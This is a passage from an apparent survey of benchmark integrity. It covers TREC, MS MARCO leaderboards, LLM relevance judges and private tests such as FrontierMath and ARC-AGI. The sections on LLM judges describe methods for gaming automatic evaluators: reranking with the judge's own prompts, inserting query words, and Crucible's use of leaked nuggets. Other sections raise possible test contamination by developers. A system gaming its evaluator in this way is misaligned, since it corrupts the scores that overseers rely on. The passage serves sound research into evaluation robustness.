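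The complaint returned when researchers began using neural networks for search. Lin (2018) revived the Melbourne findings, and *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) recounts Lin's example of two recent papers whose methods beat weak baselines but did no better than a well-tuned traditional method. The dispute largely ended with BERT, a pretrained language model that greatly improved search quality in January 2019. According to *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021), many groups reproduced the gain, and Lin withdrew the criticism.

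### Using a finished collection without overfitting to it

The Deep Learning track's organizers advise researchers to make every decision on a separate development set and to run only the final system on the TREC questions. In *TREC Deep Learning Track*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) show how using the test questions to choose a system can mislead. They trained one ranking model and saved 32 copies at different points in the training. The copy that did best on the 2019 test questions and the copy that did best on the 2020 questions came from almost the same stage of training, yet their scores on the 2019 questions differed with a p-value of 0.008, which a paper would normally report as significant.

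This is less surprising given the number of comparisons. Thirty-two copies form 496 pairs. If all the copies were equally good, chance alone would produce, on average, about four pairs with a p-value that low. If a paper reported only one pair, its readers could not know about the other 495.

The copy chosen by its development set score was close to the best on both TREC tests, so following the advice sacrificed almost no performance. Craswell and colleagues also recommend training a model several times from different random starting points and looking for methods that work on many test sets. Nobody can enforce these practices. A researcher can test on a public collection thousands of times in private, and journals tend not to publish the failures. The MS MARCO paper therefore rates reusable collections as the riskiest, public leaderboards as somewhat safer, and one-time tests such as TREC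 as the safest.

### The MS MARCO leaderboards

Microsoft's MS MARCO leaderboards withhold the answers to test queries that people had typed into the company's Bing search engine. The leaderboard for short passages opened in 2018, and the one for full web pages opened in 2020. Participants upload ranked lists of results for 6,837 passage queries or 5,793 page queries, and the organizers score them against hidden relevance labels. By April 2022, the organizers had processed 161 entries for passages and 116 for pages.

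*Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, by Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022), describes what the organizers learned. In a TREC round, all teams submit at once, but on a leaderboard each team sees how earlier entries scored, so every score reveals a little about the hidden labels to every team. If a leading group shares its code, ten other groups can each rerun it with a different random seed, and one of them will probably set a new record by luck. Together they have tuned the method to the test, though no group has broken a rule. Sharing code also makes results easier to check, so this good scientific practice conflicts with another, protecting the hidden labels.

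The rules grew in response to such problems:

- A group may submit no more than two runs in 30 days, and may not submit runs that differ only in small details such as random seeds.
- Participants encrypt their entries so that only the organizers can read them. TREC publishes its old runs, but on a live leaderboard anyone could combine the best earlier entries and take first place without a new idea.
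- Each entry must identify its organization and group. The organizers can hide the name for up to nine months so that authors can submit a paper for anonymous review.

The organizers added the identity rule after a kind of probing they had not foreseen. Some organizations entered under a vague name, sometimes from a "burner" account. They asked to have the name changed to their own if the score was good, and otherwise remained anonymous. Meta could do something similar on Chatbot Arena by testing private variants, but that site's policy allowed it.

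Limits per group require a definition of a group, and Lin and colleagues never found a clear one. Two teams from the same company count separately, and a senior researcher may reasonably belong to several teams. The organizers settle doubtful cases individually, so they do not accept entries automatically.

To check whether the rankings depended on luck, the MS MARCO organizers randomly resampled the test queries, with repetition, and ranked the entries again. In 1,000 such trials, the leading document entry stayed first 91 percent of the time and the leading passage entry 73 percent. Lin and colleagues later took this as some reassurance about overfitting, but the reassurance is weak because every trial draws from the same queries to which participants might have overfitted, as the earlier paper recognized.

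The document leaderboard provides a better check because each entry also includes results for 45 queries from TREC 2020 that do not affect the public score. The leading public entry ranked about fourth of 40 on these queries by the leaderboard's own measure and labels, and fifth or sixth by NIST's more thorough judgments. Some decline is expected by chance with so few queries, and some teams may have trained on earlier TREC judgments. Repeated submission probably does not explain the leader's success, since its institution had made only two entries, while the most active institutions had made 12, 11 and 7. These results do not rule out slower overfitting, in which the whole field learns from everyone's scores.

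The organizers considered replacing the hidden queries every quarter, which would have combined quick feedback with some of TREC's protection. They saw no fundamental obstacle but had not found the resources by 2022.

### Bringing systems to private data

Some documents, such as medical records and private email, cannot be sent to participants. Several TREC tracks have therefore kept the documents in one place and given systems access to them there. Researchers call this "evaluation as a service", a term that covers both software submission and looser arrangements.

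*Infrastructure Support for Evaluation as a Service* (Lin and Efron, 2014) describes TREC's 2005 spam track as an early case of software submission. Participants submitted their spam filters for testing on private mail. Spam filtering suits this arrangement because a filter can classify one message at a time, so a simple common interface should exclude few methods. The main drawback is that developers cannot read the messages their filters got wrong.

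The more demanding Total Recall track of 2015 simulated the work of a lawyer or medical researcher who needs to find nearly every relevant document. A system proposed one document at a time, and a server immediately replied whether it was relevant, so the system could use each answer to choose the next document. *Evaluation-as-a-Service*, by Hanbury, Hopfgartner and colleagues, reports that the track also developed a sandbox, a sealed environment in which systems could search sensitive documents without revealing them to participants. The sandbox also made it harder for others to work out how a participant's proprietary system operated. The track otherwise allowed people to help with the search, but they can't do this when the documents are hidden from them, so a sealed test loses the manual runs that make pools more complete.

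The Microblog track, on searching Twitter, could not distribute its documents to participants because Twitter's terms did not allow anyone to redistribute tweets. In 2011 and 2012, participants downloaded a list of tweets from Twitter themselves, but this was too slow for more than about 16 million. In 2013 the organizers instead put 243 million tweets behind a search interface. A participant's program sent a query and received matching tweets, each with its text and a score, which it could then reorder or use to write a better query. Participants could read every result, so the tweets were not secret in the way sequestered data is.

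Participation did not suffer. Twenty groups submitted 71 runs, making this the largest TREC track that year by number of teams. Lin and Efron considered limited diversity the greatest drawback, because everyone had to start from the same underlying search engine and a team with a new way of indexing tweets could not try it. If all the systems find similar documents, the pool will also be less complete, and later systems will be penalized as C was in the example.

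Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested this concern in *On Run Diversity in "Evaluation as a Service"* (2014). She found that the Microblog runs differed from one another about as much as the runs in TREC-8, a collection with a good reputation. However, the leave-out-uniques test suggested that the Microblog pool was less complete. Both collections benefited strongly from manual runs. Voorhees found no obvious flaws in the Microblog collection but cautioned that one track could not settle the question for every such test. Reusing the collection also requires the interface to keep running, whereas researchers can still use TREC's files from the 1990s.

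Attempts to collect whole systems have had mixed success. The MS MARCO organizers built a prototype that would have let participants submit software in a container, but researchers showed little interest. TREC participants said informally that the idea was good in the abstract but not a priority. The organizers also expected companies to hesitate to submit proprietary code. Participants had no strong reason to do the extra work, because the organizers intended to keep accepting ordinary result files.

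By contrast, more than 100 teams submitted software to the shared tasks of CoNLL, a conference on language processing, after the conference adopted the TIRA platform in 2015. Hanbury and colleagues say that participation did not fall. On TIRA, each team installs its program on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can use as its own. To test the program, the platform copies the machine into a sealed area without internet access, runs it on the hidden data, saves the output and deletes the copy. Some entries needed up to 190 gigabytes of memory. Many research teams will evidently hand over software when a contest is set up for that, but companies with valuable products may be less willing.

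### Why TREC bans advertising

TREC does not test products. Its statement on product testing explains that a valid comparison of vendors would need tighter control over the task and how each system runs. A company may enter a research prototype, or deliberately weaken one part of its system to study another, so a low score may come from an experiment the company found useful. Participants sign an agreement that prohibits advertising based on TREC results and sharply limits their use in marketing. TREC can exclude violators from later rounds.

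The advertising ban probably reduces gaming because participants have less to gain from cheating, as with NIST's similar ban in speaker recognition. Researchers also gain more from an honest failure when nobody will use it against them in an advertisement.

The ban is probably not the whole explanation. The MS MARCO leaderboards offered mainly prestige, and some organizations still probed them under obscure names. Such probing would have been pointless at TREC because no score comes back before the deadline. Nobody has separated the effect of low commercial stakes from that of a single deadline, so an evaluation that copied only one of them might not produce the same behavior.

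### Language models as relevance judges

Since 2023, researchers have tried to replace TREC's human assessors, such as retired intelligence analysts, with language models, which are faster and cheaper. *UMBRELA* (2024) presents a free program that has a model grade a passage's relevance to a query, as the assessors do. TREC used the program in its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them.

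Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared UMBRELA's grades with human ones on 77 runs from 19 teams. The two produced similar rankings of the systems, and the study concluded that the program could replace fully manual judging. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

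Here τ was 0.89, which means that the two rankings disagreed on about one pair in 18.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that weak systems inflate this figure, because any judge can tell a poor system from a good one. Among the 20 best systems, τ was 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on about one pair in four. Chance may explain part of that disagreement, since only 27 queries had human judgments.

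Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had also entered a run designed to exploit an automatic judge. The team collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had the language model GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt, and then had a model compare the highest-graded documents in pairs. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessors. The team's prompt came from an earlier study, not from UMBRELA, so keeping UMBRELA's exact prompt secret would not have prevented this.

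This attack removes the protection that TREC gets from its timing. Participants cannot get human judgments in advance, because the judgments do not exist until assessors make them. If the judge is a public model, however, a participant can run it or a similar one before the deadline and obtain something close to the answer key, even if the queries are completely new and the organizers have leaked nothing.

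Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did this, by using UMBRELA's own grades to reorder the results of all the systems:

| Systems compared | τ with human ranking, original runs | τ after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reordered systems, τ was −0.40, meaning the two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. The drop among the top 20 is small because agreement there was already poor. The change in scores was clearer, as twelve systems now had an NDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. The simulation is a severe case because it used the same grades that determined the automatic scores, whereas a participant running the same program might get slightly different ones.

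Reordering with UMBRELA also improved the systems' scores with human assessors. Because a model that judges relevance well is useful in a search engine, developers have legitimate reasons to include one. Organizers therefore cannot simply ban it, and a team may exploit the judge without meaning to. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already warned of this circularity. It suggested that a judge might remain better than the systems it evaluates if it was too expensive to use for searching or had information that those systems lacked. The first condition is weak because, as the paper acknowledges, a system can still use an expensive judge on a few top documents.

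Soboroff also objects that no system can score higher than the answer key, so a key written by a model makes that model the limit. If a better system correctly disagrees with the key, its answer is scored as an error. A human-written key also sets a limit, but Soboroff considers human performance the proper goal for a search engine.

### Writing for the judge

Judge models can also make errors that a participant could exploit. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that inserting the query or its words into irrelevant passages or passages of random words could lead models to grade them as relevant. This is difficult to exploit in an ordinary TREC search task because participants only choose among existing documents. In a RAG task, the participant's system writes the text being judged, which gives its developer much more control over that text.

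*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied that situation with 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC pilot. For each request, human assessors wrote roughly 10 to 20 *nuggets*, questions with correct answers that a good report should cover. An automatic judge, the language model Llama 3.3, checked whether each sentence of a report covered these nuggets and whether the cited source supported it. Dietz and colleagues built a system called Crucible, which generates its own nuggets and writes sentences to cover them, and then gave it secret information about the evaluation.

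When Crucible used the judge's prompts to discard sentences with unsupported citations, its citation score rose by 18 to 20 percent. When it received the assessors' nuggets, the share it covered rose by 44 to 59 percent. With both advantages, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. High scores are unsurprising when a system has been given the content the report must contain. It is more worrying that Crucible sometimes generated a nugget it had not been given. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it generated the assessor's question about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer to pay one plaintiff. Predicting the official nuggets should be easier still when a language model drafts them, as some evaluations now allow.

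Crucible received the full list of nuggets, so the experiment does not measure how many a real participant could guess. The experiment also included little human checking. The researchers compared two reports on one topic, an ordinary one and one written with inside knowledge, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts.

In a TREC 2025 track that used the automatic judge, filtering citations with the judge's own prompts raised the support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered variants were nearly tied. In another track, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks were not identical, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the automatic judge barely distinguished between systems, while human assessors still found large differences.

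TREC Auto-Judge tests programs that judge other systems' output. It began with a pilot in November 2025 and released its main test data in August 2026. Teams receive anonymous runs from other tracks and predict how the systems that produced them will score. For the 2026 test, they submit their rankings and the judge program through TIRA. The organizers planned to compare the predictions with human assessments after the 2026 conference. They started the pilot early partly to study the problem before commercial models had trained on the data.

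A judge that agrees with people about ordinary runs may still fail on runs written to get high scores from it. Dietz and colleagues are therefore supplying the track with manipulated entries from their own experiments, which teams' judges will have to grade without labels identifying them.

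## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI as private tests of language models

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles and games. The organizers of both score language models on unpublished questions, so that the models cannot have learned them from the internet. NIST can ask face recognition companies for their software, but developers of leading language models rarely hand theirs over, so both organizers query these models remotely. ARC-AGI's organizers also keep a set of questions that they never send to a developer and use only to test software that contestants submit.

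### Who paid for FrontierMath and who owns it

The research organization Epoch AI had mathematicians write original problems for FrontierMath. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Each problem has an answer, often a whole number, that a computer can check. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level.

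OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI set out the terms in January 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could read the statements and solutions of all but a held-out group. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study the test in ways its competitors could not.

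Epoch had announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its sponsor, because the contract required OpenAI's permission. It received permission shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model that December. *bruce's shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the version of the FrontierMath paper dated December 20 thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not explain until January who owned the problems or who could read them. Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

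OpenAI measured o3's record score itself. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch AI took no part in that test, which used an earlier set of 180 problems. It suggests that Epoch's own results may differ because OpenAI used more computation, better supporting software or different problems.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch told critics in the comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could run several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that scored best. Such adaptive submission can cause overfitting without any training on the test.

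### What the held-out problems can show

Besiroglu also mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch was still preparing it and planned to withhold only the solutions to its 50 problems. The economist Paul Romer objected to this in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, and wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. His objection is sound, because a company with OpenAI's resources could pay mathematicians to solve 50 such problems in a few weeks. Withholding the solutions prevents accidental training on them but does little against a deliberate effort to obtain them.

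Epoch later withheld both the statements and the solutions of some Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could access when Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, and how the model scored on each group:

| Unpublished problems | Number | What OpenAI had | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | Statements and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Statements only | 42% |
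| Tier 4 | 28 | Statements and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | Neither | 55% |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, but the groups are too small to rule out a sizable advantage. On Tiers 1 to 3, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so it is compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on the accessible problems.

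On Tier 4, the model solved 7 of the 28 accessible problems and 11 of the 20 held-out ones. If the two groups were equally difficult and access made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time. Training on the accessible solutions would have raised the model's score on the accessible problems, so the held-out problems may be easier. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern. It solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, and five of those were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If the held-out problems are easier, comparing the two groups understates any benefit from access.

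GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch's secrecy could not prevent a model from using published mathematics that made the problem easier.

### What privacy added to a near-perfect score

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4 and calls the tier saturated. Since Epoch revised it in June, the tier has had 43 problems, two of them public. The model apparently missed only one of the 41 private problems, since 40 out of 41 is 97.6 percent, which rounds to 98.

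This makes it possible to estimate the model's performance on the held-out problems without separate scores. The revision removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 that Epoch had held out remained. A model that missed one problem in the whole tier must have solved at least 12 of them. If Epoch kept these problems from OpenAI, as it had in the spring, access to the official solutions cannot explain the score.

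Privacy made this inference possible, but Epoch had already sent the problem statements to OpenAI's computers when it tested earlier models, including in ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 on Tier 4. Epoch kept the solutions to itself. To benefit from logged questions, OpenAI would have had to collect them and solve about 20 research-level problems, which it could have done. Stronger evidence that the model's ability is real comes from OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which had no answers to leak.

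Secrecy probably also made mistakes in the benchmark harder to find, because few people could read the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These made up 42 percent of the benchmark and included 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If the errors in those 19 all affected the answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 percent on the old version of Tier 4.

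Such errors can help detect contamination, because a model that works out the mathematics should disagree with a wrong answer key, while one that has memorized the key will repeat its mistakes. Epoch could therefore look for models that gave the official wrong answers more often on accessible problems than on held-out ones.

### ARC-AGI's three sets of questions

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI. In the benchmark's first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games without instructions, so a model has to discover the controls and the goal by playing.

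The score in ARC-AGI-3 depends on efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and a limit on each game's score prevents very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.

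Each version of ARC-AGI has a public set for practice and two unpublished sets. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

The foundation uses the semi-private set to test proprietary models over the internet. It calls the set semi-private because developers' servers receive the questions, so some may leak. It gives the private set only to a few trusted partners and uses it for the final ranking in its yearly Kaggle contest.

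ARC Prize contestants submit software, which runs on Kaggle's computers. According to the contest rules, contestants in 2025 saw their scores on the semi-private set on a live leaderboard, and the organizers scored submissions on the private set once, after the contest closed. Teams had to publish their solutions before they received their official private scores. This combines software submission with Kaggle's separate final test, so contestants cannot read the private questions or tune their systems to scores on them.

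The hardware is also fixed, which limits the models that can enter. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry to the 2026 contest that ran without internet access, with twelve hours on four L4 graphics processors for ARC-AGI-2 and nine hours on one larger processor for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder used an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters and had to remove parts of it and store most of the rest at three-bit precision to make it fit. A much larger proprietary model could not enter under these limits even if its developer were willing to submit the software.

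### Scores on the semi-private and private sets

In the 2025 contest, the best software scored far below the proprietary models the foundation tested remotely. A year later, the best contest software and the proprietary models had nearly the same scores on ARC-AGI-2.

| Test | Date | Set | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Private | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% |
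| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Semi-private | Land's system, using commercial models | 72.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Semi-private | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Private | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Semi-private | Claude Opus 4.6, best at release | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Semi-private | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | Semi-private | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
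| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | Semi-private | GPT-6 Astra, provider's setup | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Private | Tufa Labs, contest winner | 72.56% |

The July scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams in the December results passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize on ARC-AGI-2. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, earned the winning score offline on hidden tasks.

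With 120 tasks, a score near 90 percent has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the winner's 91.25 percent and Claude Opus 5's 90.4 percent are statistically indistinguishable. The contest result shows that a system can score above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 without seeing the questions in advance, so a leak from the semi-private set is less needed to explain Claude's score. The result doesn't rule out a leak, because Chen built a system specifically for this test, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model.

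The two September results for GPT-6 Astra differ only in how the foundation ran the model. In the standard setup, the model selects what to record in visible notes as it plays and carries them forward. The provider's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores because the standard setup compares models under identical conditions, while the provider's setup measures what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. The choice of setup changed the best score by 37 points, so outsiders need to know the test conditions as well as whether the questions were secret.

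GPT-6 Astra, run with the provider's setup at its highest reasoning level, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. This could mean that the model understands new games quickly or that it had seen these games before. Testing it on the private set would help distinguish the two explanations, but the foundation would have to send those 55 games to OpenAI's servers, and they would no longer be private. Tufa Labs' result of 72.56 percent at least shows that an offline system on modest hardware can do well on games that have not gone through a developer's servers.

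### Overfitting without a leak

ARC-AGI's organizers believe that developers have overfitted their models to the first two versions, even though the unpublished tasks remained secret. Chollet and colleagues said in January 2026 that this was happening "accidentally or intentionally", and that they could not tell which or measure how much it helped.

They attribute this to the public and hidden tasks being too similar. A developer can ask a model to invent more puzzles like the public ones, solve them, and check the solutions with a program. The developer then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. After the model has practiced on millions of such puzzles, a hidden task will probably resemble one of them. Spiesberger and colleagues found a smaller version of this effect when they trained Olmo 3 on reworded questions and its scores rose on questions it had never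 seen.

The organizers' evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI's files represent colors as numbers, and the foundation's prompt included neither the test's name nor the color each number stood for. But the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matched ARC-AGI's color code. The model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC-AGI, but the public tasks use the same color code, so the example does not show that Google trained on the semi-private ones.

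For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore gave the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones and published only 25 examples. It also commissioned an experiment on how well special preparation carries over to new games. Researchers built supporting software, called a harness, with access to only three public games, and the foundation then tested it on the full public set. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. In another game, the model scored 0 with and without it. When awarding the first milestone prize, ARC Prize (2026) reported that a contestant had also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

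Making the hidden games different limits this kind of preparation but does not prevent it, because developers now know the format. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggested that the company might have trained the model on similar games, though Anthropic had not explained the gain. On Witness, another private test of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 did not do statistically better than two other models, one of them Anthropic's Fable 5. This supports the idea that some of its progress was specific to ARC-AGI-3 but does not prove it, because Witness is only one benchmark and may measure somewhat different skills.

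The same objection applies more strongly to the contest winners, since they designed their systems for ARC-AGI. An offline test can establish that a contestant did not see the questions, but not that the system would do equally well at a different kind of puzzle. The foundation's main leaderboard is meant for general-purpose models that nobody has prepared for the test, but the foundation cannot inspect how a company trained its model.

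### What remote querying gives away

Encryption protects a question while it travels over the internet, but the developer's servers have to decrypt it before the model can read it. The servers then hold the complete question and the model's reasoning and answer. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, they receive every screen the model reaches. A developer that stored the questions could have people or a stronger model solve them.

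Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare this with the SAT, the American college admission test. Students see the confidential questions too, but they remember few of them and have limited ways to share them. A computer can store all the questions exactly, and a developer can add them to its next model's training data.

Researchers were careless about exposing test data when ChatGPT was new. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers that had used OpenAI's models and checked how the researchers accessed them against the company's data policy. They estimated that researchers had exposed the models to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in about a year. Much of this exposure came through the ChatGPT website, whose terms let OpenAI train on users' conversations. The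 figures cover data OpenAI could have used for training, since outsiders could not see what it actually used.

Evaluators now rely mainly on contracts to keep test questions private. ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree to zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store the questions or the model's responses. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, so that a leak from an old version matters less.

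Epoch's published arrangements for protecting FrontierMath vary by developer. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems it owned. Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2, a model that anyone can download, through the hosting company Fireworks "for data security", which kept the problems off DeepSeek's servers. The model did as well on public benchmarks through Fireworks as through DeepSeek's own service, but Fireworks produced so many errors that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290. An evaluator with enough hardware could run such a model itself, without sending the problems to another company.

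Web search can also leak test problems, because a model that searches for part of a problem sends that text to a search company. ARC Prize therefore keeps web search off. Epoch allowed it in some FrontierMath tests because the problems were not public and mathematicians also look things up.

A no-retention agreement can also change or prevent a test. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 76.11 percent on the public tasks and 72.9 percent on the semi-private ones. In the semi-private run, OpenAI's zero-retention mode disabled the tools that its models could use in the public run. Land lists this as one possible reason for the gap, along with technical failures on OpenAI's side and a real loss of accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

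*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the foundation declined to test Claude Fable 5 on the unpublished tasks because Anthropic required data retention for the model. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that Fable 5 still had no published ARC-AGI-3 score when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The foundation had protected its questions, but this left a leading model off its leaderboard. Anthropic has since arranged for eligible business customers to use the model without retention.

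### What an evaluator can check

The evaluator can confirm that a contract exists and that its account uses the no-retention mode. It cannot check whether a copy of a question remains in a log, a backup or an engineer's notes, because it sees only the requests it sends and the responses it receives. Anonymous accounts would make it harder for a developer to pick out the test questions, but a no-retention agreement normally requires the evaluator to identify itself.

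An evaluator could plant questions with invented details and check whether later models reproduce those details. If one does, somebody has broken the agreement. The evaluator learns much less if none does, because a small leak may leave no obvious trace. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, models trained on as many as ten copies of a test still scored close to uncontaminated ones. The evaluator also cannot use planted questions to detect that employees read the test and designed training exercises around it.

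ARC Prize compares models' scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models are more likely to have trained on the public tasks, so a shrinking gap between the scores may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. The two sets in ARC-AGI-2 are about equally difficult, and the foundation accepts a submitted system's new score only if its results on both sets are within three points of each other.

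A three-point range is narrow for such small sets. For a system that solves 75 percent of tasks, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 120 has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so even an uncontaminated system's scores would differ by more than three points over half the time. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this noise, but the check is still too imprecise to detect a small leak. Land's two scores were 3.2 points apart.

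The comparison is harder to interpret for ARC-AGI-3. The current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, but the benchmark's paper described them as easier. If the policy is right, models should already score higher on the semi-private set, and a leak of that set would widen the gap instead of narrowing it. The policy allows a difference of 15 points either way. The comparison is also uninformative once a model scores near 100 percent on both sets.

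The ARC Prize Foundation can punish a violation by removing the results, announcing the removal and excluding the company from future tests. NIST's rules for face recognition have similar penalties, but NIST runs the software itself and can see a program try to reach the network. ARC Prize would usually need a leak from inside the company or suspicious behavior in a later model to detect a violation. A secure enclave could replace some of the trust in the company with a technical barrier, as in the 2026 test of a Google model.

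### When the evaluator sells training data

Keeping questions private also forces outsiders to trust the evaluator. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and ranks their models on its own private tests in its SEAL leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that such a company has a financial reason to please the customers it ranks.

They also describe a bias that could arise without dishonesty or leaked test questions. If the same experts write training examples for a developer and later grade models' answers for the leaderboard, the developer's model has an advantage over models trained on other companies' data because it has learned what these experts consider a good answer. The conflict became more direct in June 2025, when Meta, which develops its own language models, bought 49 percent of Scale.

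Scale publicly defends its tests as private and its datasets as resistant to gaming, and Truong and colleagues note that it was planning external review. Its leaderboard pages have also carried a rule that a model can appear only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. This rule is sensible when models are queried remotely, because a developer may have kept the questions after the first test. But it does not address the overlap between training data and grading. External review could address that overlap if the reviewers were allowed to see which experts worked for which customers.

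Other private evaluators also take money from the companies they test. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published a score of 2 percent on Tier 4, though technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but names its donors and gives them no access to unpublished tasks. Its staff and board members must stay out of decisions about companies in which they have an interest. It promises to publish the results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, so that a sponsor cannot suppress a poor score. An academic panel reviews its methods but not every result.

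Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep questions and answers private but publish what a test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They rate trust in Scale's evaluations as moderate and trust in NIST's as high, partly because NIST is a neutral government agency. Publishing the design would help outsiders judge whether a SEAL test measures something useful. They would also need to know which developers bought training data from Scale, and for which skills, to judge whether the test favors Scale's customers.

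## The 2026 double-blind test of a Google model

In 2026, two outside organizations tested a Google language model inside Google's own cloud. Google DeepMind announced the pilot on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). In this "double-blind" design, a secure enclave was meant to hide the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from the evaluators and the evaluators' prompts from Google.

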